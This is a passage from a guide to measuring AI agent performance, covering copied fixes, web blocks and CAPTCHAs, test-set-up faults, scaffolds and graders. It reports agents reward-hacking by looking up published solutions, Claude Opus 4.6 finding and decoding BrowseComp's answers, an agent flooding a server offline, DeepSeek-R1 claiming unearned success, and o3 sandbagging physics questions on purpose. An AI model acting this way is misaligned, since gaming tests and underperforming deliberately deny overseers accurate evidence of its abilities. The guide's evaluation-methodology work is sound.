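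The objection fails for the empty summary, which required no ability beyond opening a file. It is stronger for answer lookup, where the agent has to search for a fix, recognise the right one and apply it. These skills are useful, but they don't include working out how to repair a bug. A company with a new bug in its private code can't look up a fix that nobody has written. If the bug is in an old version of a public library, though, the fix may well be online, and a good programmer would look for it. A pass earned by lookup is therefore good evidence that the agent can keep old software up to date, but not that it can solve new problems.

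A similar issue arose in CVE-Bench, where some agents took the target server offline by flooding it with data, without exploiting the vulnerability named in the task. A company worried about its website going down would consider that a successful attack, but it doesn't show researchers whether agents can exploit that vulnerability. CAISI now tells agents that such an attack will count as a failure, which makes clear what the score is supposed to measure.

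An agent may reveal an ability more important than the one under test. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. According to MIRI, Anthropic found two runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers, and 16 in which it tried and failed. A safety team would want to know about this, but adding the two successes to the browsing score would hide it. The evaluator should report such runs as a separate finding.

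An unearned pass also doesn't prove that the agent lacks the ability being tested. While working on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%.

### How the treatment of shortcuts changes the score

An evaluator who finds copied solutions can count them as passes, count them as failures, leave them out, or block the shortcut and rerun the benchmark. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, which makes coding software, took the last approach with SWE-Bench Pro. Cursor first had a model examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and found that Claude had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones. Cursor then removed the projects' history, restricted internet access and reran the benchmark.

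The first and last scores in the table come from Cursor. The other two are estimates that assume the audited runs produced the original score, which would mean about 637 runs passed, 401 of them with copied fixes.

| Treatment of copied fixes | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 87.1% | Producing an accepted patch when the answer may be available |
| Count them as failures | About 32% | Passing without copying, even though copying was possible |
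| Leave them out | About 72% | Passing on the remaining tasks, which may be easier or harder than the rest |
| Block lookup and run again | 73.0% | Producing a patch without access to the published fix |

Of these checks, the rerun best supports a claim about fixing new bugs. Counting copied fixes as failures would suggest that lookup had added 55 points to the score, but blocking it lowered the score by only 14. However, restricting internet access can also take away documentation that a programmer would normally use. Cursor still let agents install software packages, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

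Counting shortcuts as failures makes more sense for enforcing rules. Terminal-Bench gives a run zero on its leaderboard if the agent reward-hacked, for example by finding the solution online. This removes the reward for breaking the rules, but the zero can understate what the agent could have done without the shortcut.

METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when the attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding them left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, so the 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model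 probably wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

Shortcuts can also change which model ranks first. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses bugs from projects in several programming languages, Cursor's Composer 2.5 beat GPT-5.4 79.2% to 79.0% under the usual conditions. With lookup restricted, GPT-5.4 led 75.2% to 71.6%. A buyer who used the original scores to choose an agent for fixing new bugs would have chosen the wrong model.

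## Handling CAPTCHAs, rate limits and other web obstacles

Failed runs need the same scrutiny as successful ones, because a live website may stop an agent before it reaches the part of the task the benchmark is meant to test.

### How websites stop agents

Many site operators use bot detection software, which estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. It may block suspicious visitors or show them a CAPTCHA. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found at least one of four major bot-detection services on 35,786 popular websites, and 67% of those sites used a version that silently gives each visitor a risk score without showing a puzzle. An agent that fails such a check may see only an error message or a form that won't submit, which can look like bad navigation in the log.

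A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, so an agent that loads pages quickly may use up its allowance halfway through a task. (The next check, on the test set-up, covers limits on calls to the model itself.) Login pages require an account, and two-factor authentication also requires a code, often sent to the account holder's phone. Some sites block visitors from certain countries or show them different pages.

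Other obstacles are unintentional. A cookie notice or another pop-up can cover the button the agent needs. Sites go offline, and their owners redesign pages and remove features, which can make a task impossible or change its correct answer.

### Why the same agent can get different scores

An agent run twice on the same live tasks may get different scores, even if the model makes the same choices both times. One reason is that websites can change with the visitor's location. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. The sports site ESPN may show or hide ice hockey on its home page depending on where the visitor is, and visitors from the European Union may have to deal with a cookie notice first.

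Screening a benchmark's websites once, from one network, is not enough, because whether a site blocks an agent also depends on the agent's network address. Online-Mind2Web's designers had already removed sites protected by CAPTCHAs, as *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) still dropped 20 of the benchmark's 300 tasks because nine of the websites blocked the researchers' network.

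Scores also depend on when the benchmark is run. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain a fixed date, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Once the date passes, the evaluator has to choose a new one, and a date six months ahead may require many more clicks in the calendar than a date next week. A search for locksmiths that are "open now" has different answers at noon and at midnight.

Over longer periods, the websites themselves change. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark expired within a year. If the expired tasks were as hard as the rest, an agent that passed 60% of the original set would pass about 53% a year later (0.60 × 0.88), with no change in its ability. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 420 live tasks, reduces this problem by accepting several answers and using ranges instead of exact values, but warns that its absolute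 scores will still drift. Evaluators comparing two agents should run both in the same week, from the same network.

### How earlier studies counted blocked tasks

You often can't tell from a published score how the evaluators handled CAPTCHAs, rate limits and other web obstacles. Akkil and colleagues collected 11 sets of results on WebVoyager and recorded the test conditions for each.

| Agent | Tasks used | Location | CAPTCHAs and rate limits | Reported success |
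|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own agent | 643 | Unknown | Unknown | 44% with text only, 57% with images |
| Wilbur | 643 | Unknown | Counted as failures | 53% |
| Agent-E | 643 | India | Counted as failures | 73.2% |
| Agent-E with automatic self-checking | 643 | India | Counted as failures | 81.2% |
| Runner H | Unknown | US | Unknown | 67% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Unknown | Unknown | 89% |
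| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Unknown | Unknown | 85.8% |
| Convergence | 640 | Unknown | Unknown | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Some removed | Unknown | Unknown | 83.5% |
| Project Mariner with tree search | Some removed | Unknown | Unknown | 90.5% |
| Operator | Some removed | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

The six highest scores all come from evaluations that removed tasks. The agents also differ in ability, so removal may not be the main reason for the high scores, but it can raise a score noticeably. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. If the agent had failed all 55, its score on the full set would have been about 81% instead of 89%.

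Akkil and colleagues revised the benchmark and gave it fixed rules to make results comparable. Their version, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks. Each task names the website the agent must use, and a script sets any dates a fixed number of days ahead. A person may step in only to deal with a CAPTCHA on a site the task needs. Evaluators may repeat a run if an outside cause such as a rate limit or an outage stopped it, but not if the agent reasoned badly, clicked on the wrong thing or crashed. Akkil and colleagues also recommend using a US IP address and recording a video of every run.

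Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator passed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. CAPTCHAs probably don't explain the gap, because a person could clear them in the new test. The revised set replaced some easy questions, such as one about the men's 100-metre record, with harder ones, and an agent now failed if it found the answer on a different site. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks. The gap shows how much a score can depend on the task list and the rules, but not how much each change contributed. Operator's success rate also ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com.

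### CAPTCHAs and pop-ups in tasks that users chose

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) looked for common causes of failure in 109 tasks that members of the public had submitted. Two agents, using models picked at random from a group of five, attempted each task on the live web, and the person who had submitted it marked which steps had gone wrong. This feedback showed three recurring problems: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners, and going straight to a web address when a search might have found an easier site. In one grouping of the feedback, CAPTCHAs and similar checks accounted for 15 of 218 cases, or 6.9%.

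They then studied pop-ups separately, with 80 tasks on the BBC's website, where a privacy notice covers part of the page. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected the notice in every run but closed it in only 7.5% of them. No model closed more than 18% of the notices it detected. DeepSeek-R1 never detected the notice, because it couldn't process screenshots, but it reported success on 54% of the tasks, more than any other model.

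Anupam and colleagues conclude that R1 was misleading users. That may be true of many runs, but R1 worked from the page's underlying code, so a notice covering the screen may not have hidden the text from it. The success figures are based only on what each agent claimed, and the answers would have to be checked to find out how many claims were false.

To study CAPTCHAs in BrowserArena, Anupam and colleagues created 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably blocked their system. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to a different website in 60% of its runs. Emergence WebVoyager's rules would count those runs as failures because every task specified Expedia, though a traveller might be happy with the result. Anupam and colleagues also caution that another set-up might meet fewer CAPTCHAs, so BrowserArena is good evidence that these obstacles recur but doesn't show how often another agent will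 meet them.

### How well agents solve CAPTCHAs

An agent that meets a CAPTCHA may be able to solve it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Open CaptchaWorld*, using 225 puzzles of 20 types on a website they had built. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40%. In some failures, o3 identified the correct action but clicked in the wrong place.

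Newer models do much better on simple puzzles. *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. It then added distracting content to the page, made the puzzles harder, or required the agent's actions as well as its answer to be consistent with a proper solution. The table gives the success rates of the three leading models.

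| Test condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page, ten kinds of puzzle | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Distracting page, ten kinds | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzles, five kinds | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Actions checked too, eight kinds | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

The rows cover different sets of puzzles, so comparing them understates the decline. Claude averaged about 98% on clean pages for the five kinds of puzzle that have harder versions, so the added difficulty lowered its score by about 36 points, not 28. Gemini overtook Claude once the agent's actions also counted.

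To solve a CAPTCHA, an agent has to find the puzzle, recognise what it shows, click or drag precisely, keep track of changes and submit the answer. In HLL, weaker models misread the text or images, mid-range models often chose the right target but missed it with the mouse, and the strongest mostly failed when they had to follow a sequence or remember the state of a puzzle. GPT-5.4 solved 96% of the jigsaws but only 25% of the puzzles that required clicking icons in order. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, GPT-5 solved only 28% of its trials, partly because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out.

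An agent can also get better at these skills without its other abilities changing much. On 4,000 puzzles in CaptchaArena, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.6% and GPT-5.4 solved 49.4%, while people solved 94.1%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to solve CAPTCHAs, and it reached 71.7%, but that doesn't make it better than Gemini at helping someone plan a trip. If a travel benchmark contains many CAPTCHAs, its ranking may partly reflect which developers trained their models to solve them.

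All three benchmarks use puzzles on pages the researchers controlled. Commercial bot detection may also examine a visitor's browser, account and past behaviour, so real websites may still block an agent that scores well on these puzzles.

### Choosing a scoring rule

Suppose an agent attempts 600 tasks on live websites. It passes 330, fails 180 for ordinary reasons, and the sites block it on the other 90. If the evaluator counts the blocked tasks as failures, the score is 330/600, or 55%. If the evaluator excludes them, it is 330/510, or 64.7%. Without the blocks, the agent could have scored at most 420/600, or 70%, by passing all 90.

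The score without blocks depends on q, the share of the blocked tasks that the agent would have passed:

score without blocks = (330 + 90q) / 600

Using the 55% figure to estimate ability assumes that q is zero. Excluding the blocked tasks assumes that q is 0.647, so that they are as hard for the agent as the rest. They may well be harder. Luo's *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (MBZUAI, 2025) explains that CAPTCHAs often guard online shops, ticket sales and logins, and these sites can require long forms and many steps. If the agent would pass only 35% of the blocked tasks, which was Operator's success rate on Booking.com, its score without blocks would be about 60%.

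Excluding blocked tasks changes the score less when few tasks are blocked. Pham-Dinh and colleagues' agent passed 33.9% of the 280 Online-Mind2Web tasks they kept. Counting the 20 dropped tasks as failures would lower this to about 31.7%.

The choice of rule can still change which agent ranks first. Suppose a second agent attempts the same 600 tasks, is blocked on only 30 and passes 345. It leads by 57.5% to 55% if blocks count as failures, but trails by 60.5% to 64.7% if each agent's blocked tasks are excluded. A fairer comparison would exclude from both scores every task on which either agent was blocked. This can still hide a weakness if one agent causes its own blocks, for instance by sending requests too quickly.

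Another option is to replace a blocked website with a similar one that allows agents. This keeps the number of tasks at 600, but the score then covers only the part of the web that is open to agents. The new tasks may also be easier. Even without replacing a site, Skyvern's developers made one task easier by changing it from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars. Evaluators should therefore choose replacements before seeing how the agent does on them.

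The evaluator can measure q by having a person clear the blocks. If the agent then passes 36 of the 90 blocked tasks, its assisted score is 366/600, or 61%. The evaluator can report this beside the unaided 55%, along with the number of times a person had to help. To save time, the evaluator could help with a random sample of 30 blocked tasks. If the agent passed 12 of them, the estimate would again be 61%, with a sampling margin of about 2 points either way. This method doesn't work for silent rejections or regional blocks, which give a person nothing to solve.

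### Live websites or copies

Evaluators can avoid blocks by testing agents on copies of websites. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built copies of 11 sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and OpenTable, and wrote 112 tasks for them. They fixed all the data and dates, logged the agent in beforehand and left out CAPTCHAs, so every agent faces the same conditions. Evaluators can also add a slow connection or an error message to see how the agent copes.

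A copy of a website can include actions that live tests leave out. CAP excludes purchases and sending emails for safety, but an agent in REAL can book a stay and message the landlord without affecting anyone.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Garg and colleagues tested, passed only 41% of the tasks. The agent encountered no CAPTCHAs or logins, so they can't explain the failures. Even when an agent is blocked often in a live test, removing the blocks may not fix most of its failures.

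Akkil and colleagues point out that copies of websites tend to have simpler pages and fewer kinds of controls than real ones. Tests on copies also don't show how often real sites would block the agent. But *TimeWarp* (2026) argues that anti-bot measures already interfere with live tests and will probably become stricter. If they do, an agent's live score could fall from one year to the next even though the agent is just as capable.

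Evaluators can combine both kinds of test by measuring the pass rate on copies of websites and then checking how often blocks occur on a sample of live sites. If an agent passes 65% of tasks on the copies and is blocked on 15% of live tasks, its expected unaided success rate is about 55% (0.65 × 0.85). This assumes that the copies are as hard as the live sites and that the blocked tasks are no harder than the rest.

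### Noise, skill or refusal

Researchers disagree about how to interpret blocked tasks. Akkil and colleagues want to minimise the effect of CAPTCHAs, rate limits and outages, because these add noise to comparisons between agents. On this view, a person should clear the CAPTCHA, or the evaluator should repeat the run after an outage. In the 600-task example, the main result would be the assisted score of 61%.

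Open CaptchaWorld objects to treating CAPTCHAs as noise. It reports that a shopping agent its team was building kept getting stuck at login or checkout, and it argues that benchmarks without CAPTCHAs overestimate how ready agents are for real use. Song and colleagues likewise consider getting through these checks a core ability for an agent meant to act for a person. On this view, blocked tasks count as failures and the score is 55%.

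The 55% score describes how the agent performs in use without help, while the 61% score is better evidence of its underlying ability. A developer who wants to improve CAPTCHA solving needs a separate score for it, since neither total shows which puzzles the agent can solve.

A third view is that a CAPTCHA may be a site operator's refusal to admit automated visitors, which an agent should respect. Akkil and colleagues call it "ethically problematic" to expect agents to bypass CAPTCHAs on their own. If the operator has refused automated visitors, an agent that solves the CAPTCHA and completes the booking has broken a rule, so the evaluator shouldn't count the run as an ordinary pass. An agent that stops and tells the user has behaved correctly but hasn't booked anything, so calling that a pass would also be misleading. The evaluator could instead report 330 passes, 180 failures and 90 stops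 at a block. As with the impossible requests in τ-Bench Airline, the evaluator should check the log to confirm that the agent stopped for the right reason.

A CAPTCHA doesn't always mean that a website's operator objects to every agent. Song and colleagues note that a site may show one because the traffic resembles a crawler, a program that visits pages in bulk. A restaurant might want to stop crawlers but welcome an agent that books one table for a customer. The site's terms of use, or direct permission from the operator, are better evidence of what it allows. If the operator does forbid automated visitors, having a person solve the CAPTCHA would still break that rule, because a program would do everything else. The evaluator should then use a copy of the site or a different site that permits the test.

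## Checking whether the test set-up caused the failures

Even if an agent never visits a live website, it can fail because the evaluator left out a software package, set too small a budget or wrote a grader that rejects the right answer. The evaluator controls these causes, unlike a CAPTCHA, and can remove them and run the task again.

Kirgis and colleagues report that tool-use errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Their evidence includes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs.

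### What each cause looks like in a log

| Cause | Typical sign in the log | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing package or tool | "Module not found" or "command not found" | Install it |
| Malformed tool calls | The scaffold rejects a call, and the model sends nearly the same one again | Correct the tool's description, or the code that reads the calls |
| Memory limit | A program stops abruptly, often with exit code 137 | Raise the limit |
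| Time limit | The log ends while the agent is still making progress | Allow more time, or stop the clock during waits |
| Rate limit or API error | Error 429, timeouts or long gaps between the model's replies | Retry automatically, or run fewer tasks at once |
| Conflicting prompts | The agent finds the answer but withholds it, or its reasoning mentions instructions that clash | Remove one of the instructions |
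| Small token budget | A rushed submission near the limit, or none at all | Raise the budget |
| Unsuitable scaffold | The agent loses earlier results, or puts questions to a user who isn't there | Try another scaffold |
| Refusal | The model declines the task, or stops working on it without explanation | Report it separately |
| Faulty grader | The answer differs from the stored one only in format, rounding or method | Regrade the saved answer |

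Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail without any clear sign, which makes an agent look less able than it is. While they were building HAL, OpenAI removed the `stop` setting from the API for two of its models, which broke several scaffolds. They also found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name, and that services reselling access to many models may supply a compressed version by default. An evaluator can catch some of these changes by occasionally rerunning a model whose score is already known.

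Prompts can conflict even when each looks sensible on its own. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, tells agents not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer because it wasn't sure it had enough information. That caution might suit a user who prefers no answer to a wrong one, but it lowers a score that counts only correct answers.

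Missing packages are the easiest problem to fix. Researchers at Transluce, a research group that builds tools for studying AI systems, installed Python packages that a cybersecurity benchmark's default scaffold lacked. Performance rose by 10%, according to Kirgis and colleagues, who don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. The agent still had to do the hacking, and a real attacker could have installed the packages in minutes.

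### Fixing the fault and running the task again

An error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. An agent may send a malformed command, read the error message, correct the command and then fail because it misunderstood the task.

Anthropic has measured how often crashes change the result on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When its staff first ran the benchmark, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the containers. Anthropic's software treated the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power for each task as a hard limit, so a brief spike in memory use was enough to shut a container down. The staff then ran the same model in the same harness at six levels of resources, from the recommended amount to no limit.

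Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount, but the score changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the agents whose containers had crashed weren't heading toward a correct solution. Counting every crash as a pass would have added almost 6 points to the score, mostly for attempts that would have failed anyway.

Between that level and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4, so the drop in errors can explain less than half of the gain. The extra memory also let agents use methods that were impossible under the tighter limits. On one statistics task, some models began by installing the standard Python packages for data science. Under the tight limit, the container ran out of memory before they wrote any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory.

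Whether the tight limit is a fault therefore depends on what the score is used to claim. If the agent will run on small, cheap machines, the models that install large packages have a real weakness. If it will run on an ordinary developer's computer, the limit tests for an ability to save resources that the agent won't need. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task its stated resources and setting a separate, higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the stated amount met that condition. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 percentage points, so a correction calculated for one benchmark doesn't apply to another.

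To find out whether a particular fault caused a failure, the evaluator has to fix the fault, change nothing else and run the task again. A successful rerun is still weak evidence, because agents sometimes pass on a second attempt without any fix. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked.

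The evaluator should therefore also rerun the failures with the fault still in place. Suppose 40 failed runs contain a missing-package error. With the package installed, 14 of the tasks pass on a rerun. Without it, 6 pass. Then

passes gained from the fix = 14 − 6 = 8

The agent would have passed about 8 more tasks if the missing package had been installed, although 40 logs contained the error. Several reruns of each task would make the estimate steadier. Rerunning some of the original passes is also worthwhile, because a new package can break something that used to work.

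Tool errors need the same treatment, but the evaluator also has to decide whether the test set-up or the model caused them. In the capped GPT-5 runs on SWE-Bench Pro described earlier, a judge model attributed most of the unresolved tasks to tool errors. If a tool's description was wrong or unclear, the evaluator should correct it and run those tasks again. If the description was clear and other models followed it, the malformed calls are part of the agent's configured performance, because a product built on that model would have the same trouble.

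### Time and token budgets

A time limit can turn a small difference in speed into a large difference in score. If the harness stops runs at 60 minutes, an agent that usually needs 58 minutes will score far higher than one that usually needs 62.

Delays outside the agent also count against the hour. When a model's provider limits the number of requests, the scaffold has to wait and retry. A harness that runs hundreds of tasks at once will reach that limit sooner. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the API is slower when it is busy, though they didn't measure the effect. They suggest running a benchmark at several times and on several days. Another remedy is to limit tokens or steps instead of minutes.

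Infrastructure problems sometimes remove tasks from the score altogether. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

How much a token budget matters seems to depend on the tasks. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the cybersecurity agents mentioned earlier kept improving up to 50 million tokens, gaining about the same amount from each tenfold increase. At that rate, an agent that scored 20% with 500,000 tokens and 30% with 5 million would score about 40% with 50 million. Kirgis and colleagues take the agents' continued improvement as a sign that most evaluations understate what agents could do without token limits.

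On METR's software and research tasks, however, larger token budgets helped only a little. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens in one scaffold barely changed the model's time horizon. A 5-million-token cap might therefore have little effect on scores for METR's tasks but seriously lower them in a long simulated attack.

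METR checks whether its token budgets are large enough by plotting a graph from existing runs. For each number of tokens, the graph shows what the score would have been if every run still unfinished at that point had failed. If the curve flattens well before the limit, a larger budget probably won't help. If it is still rising at the limit, as it was for Opus 4.5, the evaluator should rerun the tasks with more tokens. A jump right at the end can be misleading, because it may only mean that agents submitted their work after a scaffold warning that tokens were running out.

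However, more computing doesn't always help. In most of HAL's comparisons, models were less accurate at a higher reasoning effort. An evaluator who wants to give a model its best chance therefore has to test different settings rather than just choose the highest.

### Correct answers that the grader rejects

A faulty grader is easier to deal with than a faulty environment, because the evaluator only needs to rescore work the agent has already done. While comparing scaffolds, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so it rescored those runs.

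Kirgis and colleagues report that a similar problem, a bug in the scoring of METR's HCAST tasks, caused a published result to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Again, they don't give the unit. METR's headline measure is a length of time, so the figure is probably relative, which would mean a true time horizon of 100 minutes was measured as 84.

Broken tasks can distort results more than broken scoring. METR read many of the failed runs from an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Removing those seven raised the model's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, an increase of about 28%. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the faulty tasks had made both models look weaker without changing how they compared.

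METR calls this a highly biased procedure because its staff looked only at failures. It misses faults that help an agent, as well as mistakes in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in the statistical method used to fit the time-horizon curve, which had overstated the horizons of recent models. Correcting it lowered them by up to 20%.

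METR later removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to reward-hack.

### How Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. In its hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code and must install the software the code needs, run the code and answer questions about the results. In late 2025, the HAL team, which maintains the leaderboard, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% using CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for this benchmark.

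Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the same model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The team spent three days checking this and published its findings in December 2025 as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78% under the original grading. Correcting the grading and the task list then raised it to 95%.

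The grading problem came from an attempt to be fair. When the team built the benchmark, it ran each paper's code three times and used the results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of the next run. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula gives

m ± 4.97s

The accepted range allows for small random differences between runs. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, the range shrinks to that number, and an agent fails if its computer rounds the last decimal place differently. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one valid answer, and Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that the designers hadn't expected.

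The team checked the model's answers by hand and marked eight of the affected tasks as correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's code needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. The percentages on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard correspond to passing 19 of 45 tasks with CORE-Agent, 35 of 45 with Claude Code, and 42 of 44 after the corrections. In the two remaining failures, the agent couldn't resolve conflicts between software packages or identify the relevant results.

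The split between 36 points and 17 depends on the order of the changes, because the team corrected the grading only for the Claude Code run. CORE-Agent may also have given correct answers that the grader rejected. If it had answered all eight regraded tasks correctly, its corrected score would be about 61% and the scaffold would account for 34 points; if it had answered none correctly, those figures would be about 43% and 52 points. Higher spending doesn't explain the gain, since the Claude Code run cost $87 and the cheaper of the two runs that scored 42% cost $153.

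The grading faults had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. A grader can therefore be accurate enough for weak agents but still score strong ones too low. Tasks that no agent has solved are a good place to look for such faults.

### One set-up for every model, or the best for each

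HAL's team had run every model in the same scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that differences in tools would not make the comparisons unfair. Before HAL, only two of its nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the same models in a single scaffold, which made it hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better model or better tools.

That approach assumes that a scaffold helps or hinders all models about equally. The CORE-Bench results, all with the original grading, contradict it.

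| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

Opus 4.1 ranks first in CORE-Agent but last in Claude Code, while its successor, Opus 4.5, moves from third to first. Each score comes from one run of 45 tasks, so chance could explain Opus 4.1's 9-point drop but is very unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's 36-point gain.

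HAL's team suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

METR's comparison gives some support to the second explanation. METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, one of METR's usual general scaffolds, where the model acts and reads the result in a simple loop. When METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them, which is practically a tie. If special training for Claude Code were the main reason for the jump on CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 should probably have done better in Claude Code than in ReAct on METR's tasks too. But those tasks are different from CORE-Bench's, so this doesn't settle the matter.

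A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its models. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Triframe in only 14.5% of METR's samples. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated time horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold, although the two sets of tasks weren't identical. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work as it goes. METR's tests had no user, but GPT-5 often ended its run in Codex by offering to do more if the user wanted.

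The size of the scaffold's effect on SWE-bench Verified scores is also uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis in which better scaffolds raised leading models' performance by as much as 20%, but they don't say whether this is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points.

Even a change of evaluation software can favour one model over another. In January 2026, METR compared its old system, Vivaria, with the newer Inspect on the same tasks. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while o3's was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. Sonnet 4.5's lead over o3 grew from about 30% to 110%. The margins of error are wide, and o3's two results were almost equal on METR's larger set of tasks. But o3 had significantly higher task scores in Vivaria, and METR thinks the prompts or other parts of the Vivaria scaffold suited o3 better.

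Evaluators can instead look for the set-up that brings out each model's best performance, which they call elicitation. This gives better evidence of underlying ability, but it also gives the evaluator many chances to tune the set-up to the test. Reporting the best score from ten scaffolds inflates the result because it partly selects for luck, as reporting the best of ten runs does.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a way to limit failures caused by the test set-up. METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. Because METR has already chosen the scaffold, a lucky result on the development tasks can't raise the final score.

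Using separate development tasks doesn't guarantee that each model gets equal effort. A company could spend a month adjusting the scaffold for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, and still report the best set-up it found for each. An independent evaluator can give every model the same number of hours, the same choice of scaffolds and the same development tasks, and publish what it tried. If the evaluator also published the shared-scaffold score, a company that already uses something like CORE-Agent could see whether it needs to change its scaffold to benefit from a new model.

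### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Some failures happen because the model doesn't try. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it had been underestimating models in a cybersecurity evaluation because it counted refusals as failures. Some were hard refusals, in which the model abruptly ended the task. Others were soft refusals, in which the model stopped engaging, and these are easier to mistake for inability. Both kinds lower a model's performance in use, but neither shows that it lacks the skill.

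Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because the answer looks like an ordinary mistake. In tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should "intentionally answer incorrectly". Kirgis and colleagues classify this as another way a score can understate capability. Only the model's written reasoning revealed the sandbagging, and not every developer lets evaluators read that reasoning.

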